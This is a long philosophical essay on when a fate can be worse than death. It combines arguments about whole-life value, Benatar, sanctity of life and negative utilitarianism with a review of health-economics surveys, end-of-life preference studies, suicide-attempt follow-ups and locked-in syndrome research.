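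An Epicurean can answer that an anaesthetised patient still exists, and normally wakes up. But the anaesthetic seems worth having even if the patient dies after the operation without waking, because it still spares him the pain of surgery. Now suppose he dies a minute before the first cut. The Epicurean has to say that this death spared him nothing, although he would have felt exactly the same in both cases. Nagel observed that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later. If neither is better for a person than the other, it is hard to see why only the coma could benefit him by preventing pain.

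To judge whether death would be better for someone, we can compare two possible lives of that person, a longer one that contains the suffering and a shorter one that ends before it. We don't need to ask how well the dead are doing. Let P be the value of the person's life so far, and R the value of the rest of it if they live on. The longer life is worth P + R and the shorter one is worth P, so dying now is better for the person if R is negative and worse if R is positive. P makes no difference, because it is part of both lives. A year at the zero level of well-being adds nothing to R, so we don't have to treat zero as a level that the dead have.

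An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Hilda, who dies at 25 after a life worth 250. If she had lived, she would have had another 25 years worth 250 and then five years of suffering worth −50. The longer life would have been worth 450, so dying at 25 is worse for her by 200, even though her life would have ended badly. If she had reached 50, she would have had only the five bad years ahead of her, and dying then would have been better for her by 50.

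Suffering can also come in the middle of a life. Suppose a 40-year-old woman's life so far is worth 300, each year of a painful illness is worth −20, and each healthy year is worth 10.

| What happens if she lives on | Value of the rest of her life (R) | Whole life if she lives on | Whole life if she dies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ill, then twenty healthy | −100 + 200 = 100 | 400 | 300 |
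| Five years ill, then five healthy | −100 + 50 = −50 | 250 | 300 |
| Ten years ill, with no recovery | −200 | 100 | 300 |

If she has twenty healthy years ahead of her after the illness, living through it is better for her than dying now. If she has only five, dying now is better, even though she would recover. So temporary suffering can be worse than death if too little good follows it. If she never recovers, dying now is better for her by 200, but her whole life is worth 100 even with the ten years of illness, so a good life can include a fate worse than death.

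The answer can also change as time passes. Suppose she has already been ill for three years and will have five healthy years after the illness. She now has two bad years ahead, worth −40, and five good ones, worth 50. R has risen to 10, so dying would now be worse for her than living on, even though the only change in her illness is that less of it remains.

A moment can therefore be bad even if the rest of the person's life is good. Having a tooth drilled is bad while it happens, but good overall if it prevents months of toothache. Similarly, a day far below the zero level doesn't make death better for someone who has enough good days to come.

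When nobody knows whether the suffering will end, R is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the woman will either recover and have twenty healthy years (R = 100) or be ill for ten years and die (R = −200). If she had to make a single, final choice, living on would be the better choice only if her chance of recovery were above two in three.

Pavelich accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks it can be rational to choose a treatment that shortens life and reduces suffering over one that prolongs both, because each option leaves some life to compare. But he denies that anyone can compare a painful life with no further life. It is hard to accept one comparison without the other. Suppose that two treatments would each give a patient the same pleasant month, after which one would lead to death and the other to a year of agony. Her only reason to choose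 the treatment that leads to death could be that missing the year of agony is better for her, and she would miss it by being dead. That reason seems just as good if the pleasant month shrinks to a day or a minute, but Pavelich has to say that she no longer has it if the choice is between immediate death and a year of agony.

Pavelich also discusses a difficult case for his view, from the Falklands War of 1982. An Argentine soldier was burning to death after an explosion of jet fuel, and a British medical sergeant who couldn't rescue him shot him. A court martial acquitted the sergeant. Pavelich agrees that killing the soldier was good, but not that it was good *for him*. He suggests that the suffering had already destroyed the person, leaving nobody to benefit, though he admits that this may be wrong. One reason to doubt it is that if someone had put out the fire, the soldier might have survived,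 and we would then say that he had been in agony and his rescuers had saved him from more of it, not that they had brought a person back into existence.

### Three things people mean by the phrase

On the whole-life comparison, a fate is worse than death when the rest of the person's life has negative value for them. But people also call a fate worse than death when the person prefers death to it, or when the person, while enduring it, would refuse to go on whatever anyone offered in return. All of these may be true of someone under torture with no hope of release, but in other cases only some of them are.

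A person can prefer death even if the rest of their life would be good. Severe depression, for example, can convince someone that nothing will ever improve, when the depression will lift and they will be glad to be alive. Conversely, a dying horse presumably has no concept of death and so can't prefer it, even though the rest of its life may contain nothing except pain. Pavelich reports that nearly all pet owners think there is a level of suffering at which it is in an animal's interest to die.

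Someone can also refuse to go on, whatever they were offered in return, although the rest of their life would be good. A patient having surgery without anaesthetic might do so while the knife is cutting, even with decades of good life ahead. Burney may have been in this state for part of her twenty minutes. A prisoner serving a life sentence in dull misery, with no prospect of release, might be in the reverse position. If every remaining year is slightly below the zero level, the rest of his life has negative value, but he might gladly accept another year in prison if a year of freedom followed it.

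That prisoner might also prefer death, so someone can prefer death to a condition and still be willing to accept the condition for some reward. It is harder to find someone who would refuse a condition whatever the reward but doesn't prefer death to it. Someone passing a kidney stone might turn down any reward for another minute of the pain and still want painkillers, not death. But if only death could stop the pain and she chose to live, she would be accepting more pain with her future as the reward. The clearest cases involve a preference that changes over time. Before the attack starts and after it ends, she might prefer living through it to dying, and lose that preference only while the pain is at its worst.

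### Lives not worth starting and lives not worth continuing

Suppose someone's first thirty years are worth −300 and the rest of their life will be worth 100. The whole life is worth −200, so perhaps it would have been better if it had never begun. But dying at thirty would be worse still, because it would leave the total at −300. Whether a life is worth continuing depends only on what is left of it.

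The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, separates the two questions for another reason. Before anyone exists, there is nobody to miss the good things in life. A person who already exists has interests, and death can deprive them of good things they would have had. Benatar adds that death is bad because it annihilates the person, even when their life is bad. This would lower the point at which death becomes better for someone. If annihilation is itself a harm of, say, 50, then R has to be below −50.

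Klampfer (*Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, 2024) and Leak (*Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, 2026) argue that, despite these points, Benatar's view still implies that death is usually better than living on. Benatar thinks even the best lives are very bad. If so, Leak argues, R is negative for almost everyone. Optimism can raise R. If a person's future would otherwise be worth −20 and optimism adds 30, R is 10. But Leak thinks that if lives are as bad as Benatar believes, very few are close enough to zero for optimism to make R positive.

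Leak also doubts that annihilation is very bad in itself. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a man who can interrupt his life with a long coma, which would postpone his death without adding or removing any experiences. If he chooses the coma, he must object to something about death besides the loss of good experiences. But Leak points out that it would be more sensible for him to give up the coma for slightly more good in his life, even though he would then die sooner. If so, annihilation in itself is only slightly bad.

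These criticisms depend on Benatar's bleak estimate of how well people's lives go. Klampfer grants that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing. Anyone who thinks most lives contain more good than bad can accept this, and has no reason to think death would be better for most people.

### The claim that no fate is worse than death

A contributor to an online forum has suggested calling people "endurists" if they believe that no amount of suffering could justify choosing death, and "serenists" if they believe that some amount could. By this definition, someone who would choose death only to avoid a lifetime of torture is a serenist. But the contributor also describes serenists as people who think suffering is the worst thing that can happen to anyone, which is a much stronger claim. "Endurist" is ambiguous too, since people might reject choosing death because they think it is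 wrong or because they think more life is always better.

Those who believe in the sanctity of life think that it is wrong. They hold that nobody may intentionally end a human life. They can consistently accept that a patient would be better off dead, since they are making a claim about what people may do. The forum author's main example of pure endurism is the Catholic Church, but the Church doesn't teach that doctors must prolong life at all costs. Its Catechism, which Pavelich quotes, allows painkillers that may shorten a dying person's life as long as death is "not willed as either an end or a means". (Augustine and Aquinas, who expected endless punishment for some of the dead, had a further reason to doubt that death is an escape.)

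The burning soldier is the hardest case for this view. The sergeant killed him as a means of ending his pain, which the Catechism's rule forbids. A defender could say that the sergeant did wrong but doesn't deserve blame, but this still implies that he ought to have let the soldier burn. A better defence is that exceptions are dangerous. Once people are allowed to kill to end suffering, those who are ill, disabled or expensive to care for may come under pressure to die, and others may be too quick to decide that their lives are below the zero level. This is a serious reason to keep a strict rule, but it gives us no reason to think that burning to death was better for the soldier.

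Kant's argument against suicide, as Pavelich presents it, also concerns what is permissible. Kant thought that people who kill themselves to escape suffering treat themselves as a mere means to that end, and that the worth of a rational agent outweighs any pain. The argument is weaker when the pain has destroyed the person's ability to reason, as it presumably had for the soldier.

To show that no fate is worse than death, one would have to argue that being alive is good for a person whatever their life contains. In *Lecture 20* of his Yale course on death, Kagan contrasts the view that life is a neutral container, worth exactly as much as its contents, with the view that being alive has value of its own. Nagel held a version of the second view. He thought that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living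 even when the bad in it outweighs the good.

If each year of conscious life is worth an extra 15, a year of the woman's illness is worth −5 instead of −20. Ten years of it are worth −50, which is still worse than death. If the extra value is 25, each year of illness is worth 5, and no length of it is worse than death. But an illness twice as painful, at −40 a year, would then be worth −15 a year, which is worse than death. Nagel allowed that enough suffering can perhaps outweigh the value of experience.

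If no fate is worse than death, existence must have a value that no amount of suffering can cancel. This is a lexical view like those about torture and hangnails, except that life takes priority over everything else. It implies that a month of torture ending in death is better for the victim than a painless death at the start of that month, because the victim lives a month longer, and that even one more second alive is worth any amount of agony. It also faces the problem Huemer raised about risk, since it implies that people should accept years of torture to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying a second too soon. Probably few people who say that life is always worth living would agree to that.

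### Living on for other people

Someone may have good reason to live through a fate that is worse than death for them. A father in constant pain might stay alive until his daughter has grown up because she needs him. He may be right to do so even though the rest of his life has negative value for him. His reason is her good, so it doesn't show that living on is better for him.

It is less clear how much suffering other people can ask someone to bear for their sake. Knutsson and Vinding describe a principle that the philosopher Ohlsson proposed in 1979, that it is unacceptable to benefit people whose lives are acceptable if this requires someone else to die, suffer unbearably or be degraded. Under this principle, if the father's pain became unbearable, relatives who only wanted to put off their grief could not ask him to go on living. A young daughter with nobody else to look after her would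 have a stronger claim, because her life might not be acceptable without him. The principle also protects the father from relatives who would benefit from his death.

### Suffering-focused views

A person can think that some fates are worse than death without giving suffering special weight. In the sums above, a year of illness gets no extra weight, and ten years of illness without recovery are still worse than dying. Suffering-focused views go further and prioritize reducing suffering over other goods. Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, distinguishes pure, negative-leaning and lexical-threshold versions, which have different implications for the woman who will be ill for five years and then healthy for twenty.

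On the pure version only suffering counts, so her healthy years are worth nothing and R is −100. But the same reasoning would make death better than a long and happy life with a single headache in it. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* calls this basic version "trivially false", on the grounds that preventing a pinprick is less valuable than creating an astronomical amount of happiness. A negative-leaning view avoids this problem by counting happiness but giving suffering extra weight. If suffering counts three times as much, R is −300 + 200, or −100, and death is again better for her, as it is at any weight above two. On a lexical-threshold view, the answer depends on whether her illness ever becomes unbearable, because no number of healthy years can make up for unbearable suffering.

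Burney is the most difficult case for the lexical version. It implies that if even one minute of her operation was past the threshold, it would have been better for her to die painlessly the night before and lose the twenty-nine years that followed. Most people would find this very hard to believe.

A defender could answer that Burney's choice to have the operation doesn't settle the matter if she would have refused to go on once the cutting began. She wasn't yet in agony when she chose, and she may have been unable to imagine how bad it would be. This worry is reasonable, but a refusal during the operation would have a similar weakness, because a person in agony may be unable to give any thought to the next twenty-nine years.

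## How people rank bad conditions against death, and how duration changes the ranking

Health economists have asked thousands of people which conditions they would find worse than death. Health services must compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that make it more bearable, and for this they need a scale that includes both bad health and death. The answers show what people prefer, which may differ from what would be better for them. They also show whether the preference changes with how long a condition lasts.

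### The time trade-off

Many of these surveys describe conditions with the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its original version grades each at three levels, from no problems to extreme ones, which makes 243 possible states. A newer version has five levels and 3,125 states.

A common way to score a state is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living in the state for ten years and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two lives equally good. If x healthy years match t years in the state, the state's value is x/t, so a state scores 0.6 if ten years in it match six healthy ones. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0, which corresponds to the zero level. Multiplying a state's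 value by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.6 are worth six QALYs.

The procedure breaks down when the state is worse than death. The lowest possible offer is zero healthy years, which means dying now, and the person would still prefer that to the ten bad years.

Researchers therefore used a different task for these states, in which a person chooses between dying now and a ten-year life that begins in the bad state and ends in full health. Suppose the person finds four bad years followed by six healthy ones exactly as good as dying now. The whole life is then worth 0 and its healthy part is worth 6, so the four bad years must be worth −6, or −1.5 each. In general, with x healthy years out of t, each bad year is worth −x/(t − x).

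*A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO* (Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues, 2010) explains why the results are hard to use. Someone who finds two bad years and eight healthy ones equal to dying now gives the state a value of −4. If it takes nine healthy years to make up for one bad year, the value is −9. In the ordinary task, a difference of one year always changes the value by 0.1. The lowest possible value also depends on the smallest unit of time used, and is −19 for half-years and −39 for quarters. Researchers usually compress the negative values so that none falls below −1. On the compressed scale, a rise from −0.5 to 0 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 0 to 0.5, although QALY calculations treat the two as equal.

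The lead-time version avoids the second task by putting healthy years before the bad ones. Suppose someone judges ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state to be equal to four healthy years. If v is the state's value, then 10 + 10v = 4, so v = (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. If the answer had been thirteen healthy years, v would have been 0.3. The same question works for states better or worse than death, and nobody has to say outright that they would be better off dead. It also resembles the comparison of whole lives described earlier.

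Devlin and colleagues tried several versions on 200 members of the public. Of those whose answers put the worst state below zero, 70% also said it was worse than being dead, so a negative score doesn't always match a person's stated opinion. The scores also changed with the number of healthy years on offer. When the healthy years came after the bad ones instead of before, people gave up less time to avoid severe states, so they apparently weren't just adding up the good and bad years.

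### Maximal endurable time

A QALY calculation gives each state one value and multiplies it by the time spent in that state. More time is always better if the value is positive and always worse if it is negative. A state therefore can't be better than death for two years and worse than death for twenty.

Some people's preferences don't fit this model. In 1982 Sutherland and colleagues reported that the longer a severely disabling state would last, the more people preferred death to it, and they called the point at which people stop wanting more time in a state their "maximal endurable time". For example, someone who values each of the first two years of an illness at 0.3 and each later year at −0.1 has a maximal endurable time of two years.

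| Years in the state, followed by death | Total value | Compared with dying now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Better |
| 2 | 0.6 | Better, and the best length |
| 5 | 0.3 | Better |
| 8 | 0 | Equally good |
| 10 | −0.2 | Worse |

No constant value can produce this pattern. The person prefers two years in the state to dying now, so the value would have to be positive, but they also prefer two years to five, so it would have to be negative. If a survey used a ten-year period, as time trade-off surveys usually do, the state would rank slightly worse than death, even though the person would choose it over death for any period shorter than eight years.

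The maximal endurable time here is two years, but death becomes preferable only after eight. *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) points out that comparisons with immediate death can't identify the maximal endurable time, so researchers also have to ask people to choose between different lengths of the same state.

These preferences could support the view that later suffering counts more, but they have other possible explanations. People may expect the later years to feel worse. They may also dislike the thought of dying today, whatever they think of the state. Suppose each year in the state is worth −0.1, but having time to say goodbye adds 0.3 once. One year is then worth 0.2 in total, and five years are worth −0.2. The person would accept one year and refuse five, although every year is equally bad.

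Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, found signs of both motives when they interviewed 21 Australian adults. Most participants thought the final few weeks mattered because they could use them to say goodbye, put their affairs in order or pass on computer passwords. Almost half showed a maximal endurable time for some very poor state, with tipping points from three months to two years. One said they could "soldier on" for a while, and another chose the shorter time to suffer less. Wanting to say goodbye and settle affairs might explain a tipping point of a few weeks, but it is a less convincing explanation for one of two years.

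### Why some surveys miss it

A time trade-off can hide these preferences. Suppose someone would rather live ten years with severe migraine than twenty. If asked how many healthy years would be as good as each, they might say four for the ten years and eight for the twenty, the same proportion both times. Eight healthy years are better than four, so these answers imply that twenty years of migraine are better than ten, which contradicts the person's direct choice. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues cite earlier studies with reversal rates of 74% to 86%.

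The same thing happens with the standard gamble, which asks what risk of immediate death someone would accept for a chance of full health. Researchers asked 59 people whether they would rather live for ten or twenty years in several migraine states, and 48 preferred ten years in at least one of them. Each of the 48 then gave the gambles they considered equal to ten and to twenty years of that migraine. Thirty-four of them (71%) reversed their preference and chose the gamble equal to twenty years, more than the half expected by chance. Participants could show a maximal endurable time in any of several states, so we can't infer from the 48 how common the preference is for any one illness.

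People may also fail to combine duration with severity. When two options shared a symptom, some of the Australian participants ignored it, even if one option lasted longer. One said they "just put a line through it". But if both options involve severe pain, one for five years and the other for ten, the second involves twice as much of it. Such answers can make duration seem less important than the person would consider it on reflection.

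### How many people have a limit

In *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration* (2007), Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues asked 123 Dutch adults whether health states of various lengths were better or worse than being dead. Of these adults, 28% valued a severe state less the longer it lasted, though they still preferred it to death.

Some people prefer a bad state to death for a few years but not for longer. *The Better than Dead Method* (van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues, 2014) found fewer such preferences than the 2007 study did. Its online survey of 291 Dutch adults covered 50 states lasting from one to forty years. On the five states that could be compared across the two studies, 15% of respondents preferred at least one to death for five years but not for twenty. Overall, the values people gave to states hardly depended on how long the states lasted. But respondents spent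 a median of only four seconds on each of 108 questions, compared with twenty seconds in the 2007 study. When 41 of them answered some questions again, the fastest third were much less consistent than the others. Van Hoorn and colleagues suspected that people had rushed, which could have hidden some real limits on how long they would accept a state.

Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues found many more such cases when they asked 90 economics students in Spain about seven health states, each lasting 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 years. When the students chose between pairs of lengths, 48% showed a maximal endurable time for at least one state, and when they ranked all five lengths together, 71% did. Maximal endurable times were most common for a state with extreme pain in which the person could walk but not wash, dress or carry on their usual activities. They were less common for the worst state, in which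 the person was also confined to bed and extremely anxious or depressed, because many students wanted as little time in that state as possible.

Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues concluded that maximal endurable time mainly affects states of middling severity. But apart from immediate death, the shortest duration they offered was thirteen years. A student who could bear the worst state for at most six months would have preferred death to every duration offered, and the researchers would have recorded the student as unable to bear it at all. The experiment would have missed all the tipping points that the Australian participants described, because none was longer than two years.

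Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues cite a study by Robinson and Spencer in which most of the people who broke the standard model showed the opposite pattern, ranking short spells of a state below death and long ones above it. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their own experiment. The studies suggest that a substantial minority of people have a limit on how long they would endure some states, but the share depends so much on the durations and tasks used that no single percentage is very reliable.

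### Religion, and people who never choose death

Lang, Lipman and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United Kingdom for *The Effect of Perspective, Duration, and Views on Death*, using a design based partly on whether respondents were religious. Respondents compared death with five states, each at four durations. Non-religious respondents considered a larger share of the states worse than death when the states lasted longer. People who ranked more states below death tended to be less religious and to support euthanasia more strongly. But religion made little difference to how many people had a maximal endurable time, and none to how people ranked the states against death when no duration was given.

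One possible reason is that choosing between death and a number of years feels more like deciding to die than ranking conditions does. People who think it is wrong to choose death may therefore refuse to, and the surveys can't separate this moral refusal from a belief that the life would still be worth living. In van Hoorn and colleagues' survey, religious respondents preferred life in a bad state in 76% of their answers, compared with 65% for non-religious respondents.

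A minority never choose death. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, offered 76 adults in England a choice between dying now and living ten years in the worst EQ-5D state. Eighteen of them (24%) chose the ten years. When asked, fourteen of the eighteen couldn't think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die now than live with it for ten years. The other four mentioned conditions such as locked-in syndrome, cancer and vegetative states. A person in a vegetative state may feel nothing, so suffering may not have been what these people most wanted to avoid.

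In the Dutch online survey, 50 of the 291 respondents preferred every state to death, even for forty years. Many of them may not have meant it, since 78% of the people who gave the same answer throughout were among the fastest third. Haste is less likely to explain the answers in the English interviews, which lasted 46 minutes on average. But those fourteen people were thinking about health problems, so their answers don't show that they would also prefer ten years of torture to death.

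### When less time makes death more attractive

In *Does context matter?*, Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a shorter prognosis made more states worse than death, the opposite of what we would expect if long duration is what pushes a state below death. They surveyed 5,371 people in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Respondents repeatedly picked the best and worst option from two health states and immediate death. In half of the questions, they imagined having a terminal illness, with either three months or two years to live and either limited or adequate support.

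The table compares the questions without a story to those with a three-month prognosis and limited support. The figures are shares of the 3,125 possible states, not of people, and are estimated from the group's choices.

| Country | States worse than death, no story | States worse than death, three months and limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
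| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The short prognosis alone can't explain the increase, because the story also added a terminal illness and a lack of support. Kinchin and colleagues judged that life expectancy had a larger effect than support. However, limited support changed how people valued death in all three countries, while adequate support had no significant effect in any of them. The countries differed when the researchers examined the four stories separately. In Australia, only three months with limited support had a significant effect on the value of death. In the United Kingdom, both three-month stories had a significant effect. In Ireland, only two years with limited support did, which Kinchin and colleagues thought people might see as prolonged suffering.

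The Irish result fits the idea that a bad state is worse the longer it lasts, but the British and Australian results don't. A possible explanation is that dying now avoids a harm that doesn't depend on how much time is left. Suppose life in some state is worth 0.2 a year, but dying of the illness without enough support would be a further harm of 0.1. With two years left, living on is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. With three months left, it is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so dying now is better. The state itself is equally good in both cases, but three months of it is too little to make up for the harm at the end.

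This explanation is speculative, since the survey included no question about people's reasons. But it fits the whole-life comparison, in which a short life can rank below death just as a long illness can. The survey is evidence against a general rule that longer conditions rank lower, but it doesn't show that the people with a maximal endurable time were mistaken about their own preferences.

### Seriously ill patients

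Most people in these surveys were not seriously ill, but between July 2015 and March 2016, the physician Emily Rubin and her colleagues interviewed 180 patients in a Philadelphia hospital. According to The Penn Gazette, the patients were at least 60 and had advanced cancer or serious heart or lung disease. They rated single impairments, with no duration specified, on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

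HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 69% of the patients rated incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 54% of needing care around the clock. These figures include patients who rated the condition "neither better nor worse" than death, so they overstate how many would prefer to die. More than 70% thought that living in a wheelchair would be much or somewhat better than death.

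Rubin herself warned against taking the answers literally. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, written for CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, she noted that some patients may have pictured incontinence as part of a general decline, and others as an isolated problem. Asking about one impairment can also lead people to overlook everything else in their lives. Most of the patients weren't living with the conditions they rated.

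In later interviews, researchers asked why people rank some states below death. In a study of 29 seriously ill older adults living at home, reported by SAGE Palliative Medicine & Chronic Care (2022), the most common features of such states were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana, whose reasons for preferring death included sparing themselves and their families the cost of care. Someone who would rather die than have their family pay for care may not think that living on would be worse for *them*. Their answer still counts as "worse than death", so it is an unreliable measure of how bad their own life would be.

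*Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents* reports that mortality was high among residents with severe impairments, but that many lived with them for prolonged periods, especially younger residents and those with dementia. We can't tell from ratings that omit duration whether a patient who would accept a few weeks of such an impairment would also accept several years.

### Whether to keep death on the scale

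Some of these difficulties come from using "dead" as a fixed point. Devlin and colleagues' English interviews show how much this choice affects the scores. The researchers first scored each person's answers on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for full health, then found where death belonged on that scale. If death is at d, moving it to zero turns the score of the worst state into −d/(1 − d). A person who puts death halfway up the scale gives the worst state −1, and one who puts it at 0.9 gives it −9. One respondent's answers implied a score of −31, and the researchers left that person out of the average. The method could not produce a score for the eighteen people who never chose death, because death lay somewhere below the bottom of their scale.

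The wording of the questions adds further noise. Peasgood and colleagues described immediate death as passing away, for instance from a heart attack, which some participants found frightening and others found appealingly quick. One thoughtful participant preferred three years in the worst state to immediate death when thinking about family, but later preferred a clean heart attack to six months in a milder state.

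A scale from the worst state to full health would avoid these problems. People could say how much worse severe pain is than immobility without imagining their own death, and those who would never choose death could take part on equal terms. But the scale couldn't show whether anyone considers a state worse than death, or compare a treatment that relieves pain with one that saves a life. Health services would still have to make that comparison, so they would need another way to value death relative to the other states. The lead-time method is a partial compromise, since it asks people to compare longer and shorter lives, but it can't measure how bad a state is for someone who refuses to give up any time.

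### What imagined states leave out

Even a perfect scale would record only what people expect a condition to be like. In *People in states worse than dead*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) looked for people already living in states scored below death. They used the older British scores, which put about a third of the 243 EQ-5D states in that range. Among 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over, 115 were in one of these states. About 45% of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives.

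People often adapt to conditions they once dreaded, but the scoring method may also be at fault. A newer set of scores, based partly on the lead-time method, puts only about 5% of the 3,125 states below death. The Swedish survey didn't ask whether people would rather be dead, and it may have missed those who suffered most because they had already died or were too ill to reply.

People answering a questionnaire also know exactly how long the imagined condition will last, but patients in a real one seldom do. If someone accepts two years in a terrible state on a questionnaire, that answer doesn't show whether they would accept the state without knowing how long it would last.

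## Whether a preference for death is a reliable guide

People often conclude that a fate is worse than death because someone would rather die than live through it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The person prefers death to the fate.
2. People are the best judges of what is good for themselves.
3. So the fate is worse than death for that person.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because even the best available judge can be wrong. A patient may predict her future happiness better than her doctors can and still predict it badly. The argument needs a stronger second premise, that people are right about whether it is good for them to go on living.

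How reliable a preference for death is depends on what makes a life good. If it is good for people to get what they want, the preference is strong evidence that death would be better for them, unless it rests on a mistake. If what matters is how life feels, the preference is only a forecast of feelings. The speaker at a lecture for the Office of Health Economics (2008) made the same distinction between "decision utility", which measures what people want, and utility as a measure of experience. Quality-adjusted life years are based on preferences, and the speaker saw many reasons to doubt that those preferences predict what it is like to live in a health state.

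The first premise can fail too, because someone may prefer death in March and not in September.

### How much the preference changes

The psychologist Lisa Lockhart and her colleagues asked 50 elderly people to rate seven conditions as better or worse than death, then asked them again 5 to 16 months later. The conditions included coma, severe uncontrollable pain, and an inability to reason or remember. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, for four of the five most severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of those who had first rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death.

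Some of these people may have been close to undecided both times, so a passing mood was enough to change their answer. But answers changed more when the interviews were further apart, which careless answering alone wouldn't explain. At least two-thirds of those who had rated a condition worse than death did not reverse their rating.

Some people's preferences about medical care also change over time. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans, 700 of whom changed their minds within eight years about limiting treatment in a living will. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 86% of frail older people were consistent about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61% about the importance of extending life. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older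 people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, reviewed 40 studies and found little research on people over 80.

These participants were mostly not about to die, but *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) studied cancer patients in palliative care. Twice a day, the patients marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line. A patient's typical change was under 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were twelve hours or thirty days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over twelve hours and 68 over thirty days. So the will to live was usually steady, with occasional large swings. The averages for the largest changes somewhat exaggerate the instability, since anyone who gives dozens of ratings will probably give a few unusual ones.

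In a later analysis, reported in Psychiatric News, Chochinov and Tataryn grouped the patients by how their will to live changed over a stay that averaged 22 days. It stayed high in 95 patients and low in only five, while 29 lost it and 16 gained it. A doctor who met one of those 16 on a bad day could easily have mistaken a temporary state for a settled one. But change can also go the other way, as it did for the 29 who lost their will to live. We also can't draw conclusions about the sickest patients from the study, because only 168 of the 585 people admitted were both well enough to take part and willing to.

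A low will to live is also different from a preference for death, and a patient can want both to live and to die. In *Withstanding ambivalence is of particular importance*, palliative care experts described patients who said they wanted to die while asking for curative treatment. Such patients may have no single preference that premise 1 could describe.

### After a suicidal crisis

People who survive a suicide attempt have acted on a preference for death, at least for a moment. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques, Brown and colleagues, 2005) reports on interviews with 393 survivors in Philadelphia, held soon after they reached hospital in the early 1970s. Of these survivors, 36% were glad to be alive, 43% were ambivalent and 22% wished they had died. The common belief that nearly everyone is glad to have survived is therefore too simple,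 at least for the first days.

Over the next five to ten years, 20 of the 393 died by suicide. The risk was higher among the 85 who had wished they had died, but 77 of them did not die by suicide in that time. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 41 studies and estimated that 7.4% of survivors die by suicide within ten years.

Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, which is a strong reason to protect people and get them help during a crisis. It is weaker evidence that survivors come to see their lives as good, because someone can stay alive out of duty to their children, and crises can return. In *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, 8.3% of young people treated at hospitals for a first episode of self-harm attempted suicide within a year, though only 0.26% died by suicide.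 The follow-up studies also leave out everyone who died in their first attempt, some of whom may have had a more lasting wish to die.

A suicidal crisis also differs from the cases that philosophers usually discuss. Someone in despair may be wrongly certain that nothing will improve, while a patient with an incurable disease may correctly expect a painful decline. The follow-up studies are good evidence against trusting a preference for death that rests on hopelessness, but they don't show that all preferences for death rest on it.

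### Living with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues* covered 3,332 people at conferences across Europe, most of them not physicians. Of these, 56% said they would not wish to be kept alive in this condition.

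For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and analysed 65 replies. Patients rated their present well-being from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Forty-seven (72%) rated it 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

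The 72% figure is much less certain than it looks. Seventy-seven of the people invited never replied, and Bruno and colleagues excluded another 26 who gave incomplete answers. Those 26 had more physical pain than the patients in the analysis. The share of invited patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues thought most of the biases made the group look happier than it was. Patients also needed a helper to answer, which may have discouraged complaints. Many were no longer completely locked in, since 70% had recovered some limb movement and 55% some speech.

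A rating of 0 on this scale marks the midpoint between someone's best and worst periods, not the zero level of well-being. A fortunate person's worst period might have been well worth living through. The answers about resuscitation are harder to reconcile with a happy life, since only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to restart their hearts after a cardiac arrest. The others may have feared further brain damage, or have been content to live without wanting to fight for more time. We can't tell which from the survey, so we can't conclude that all the happy patients thought continued life was good for them.

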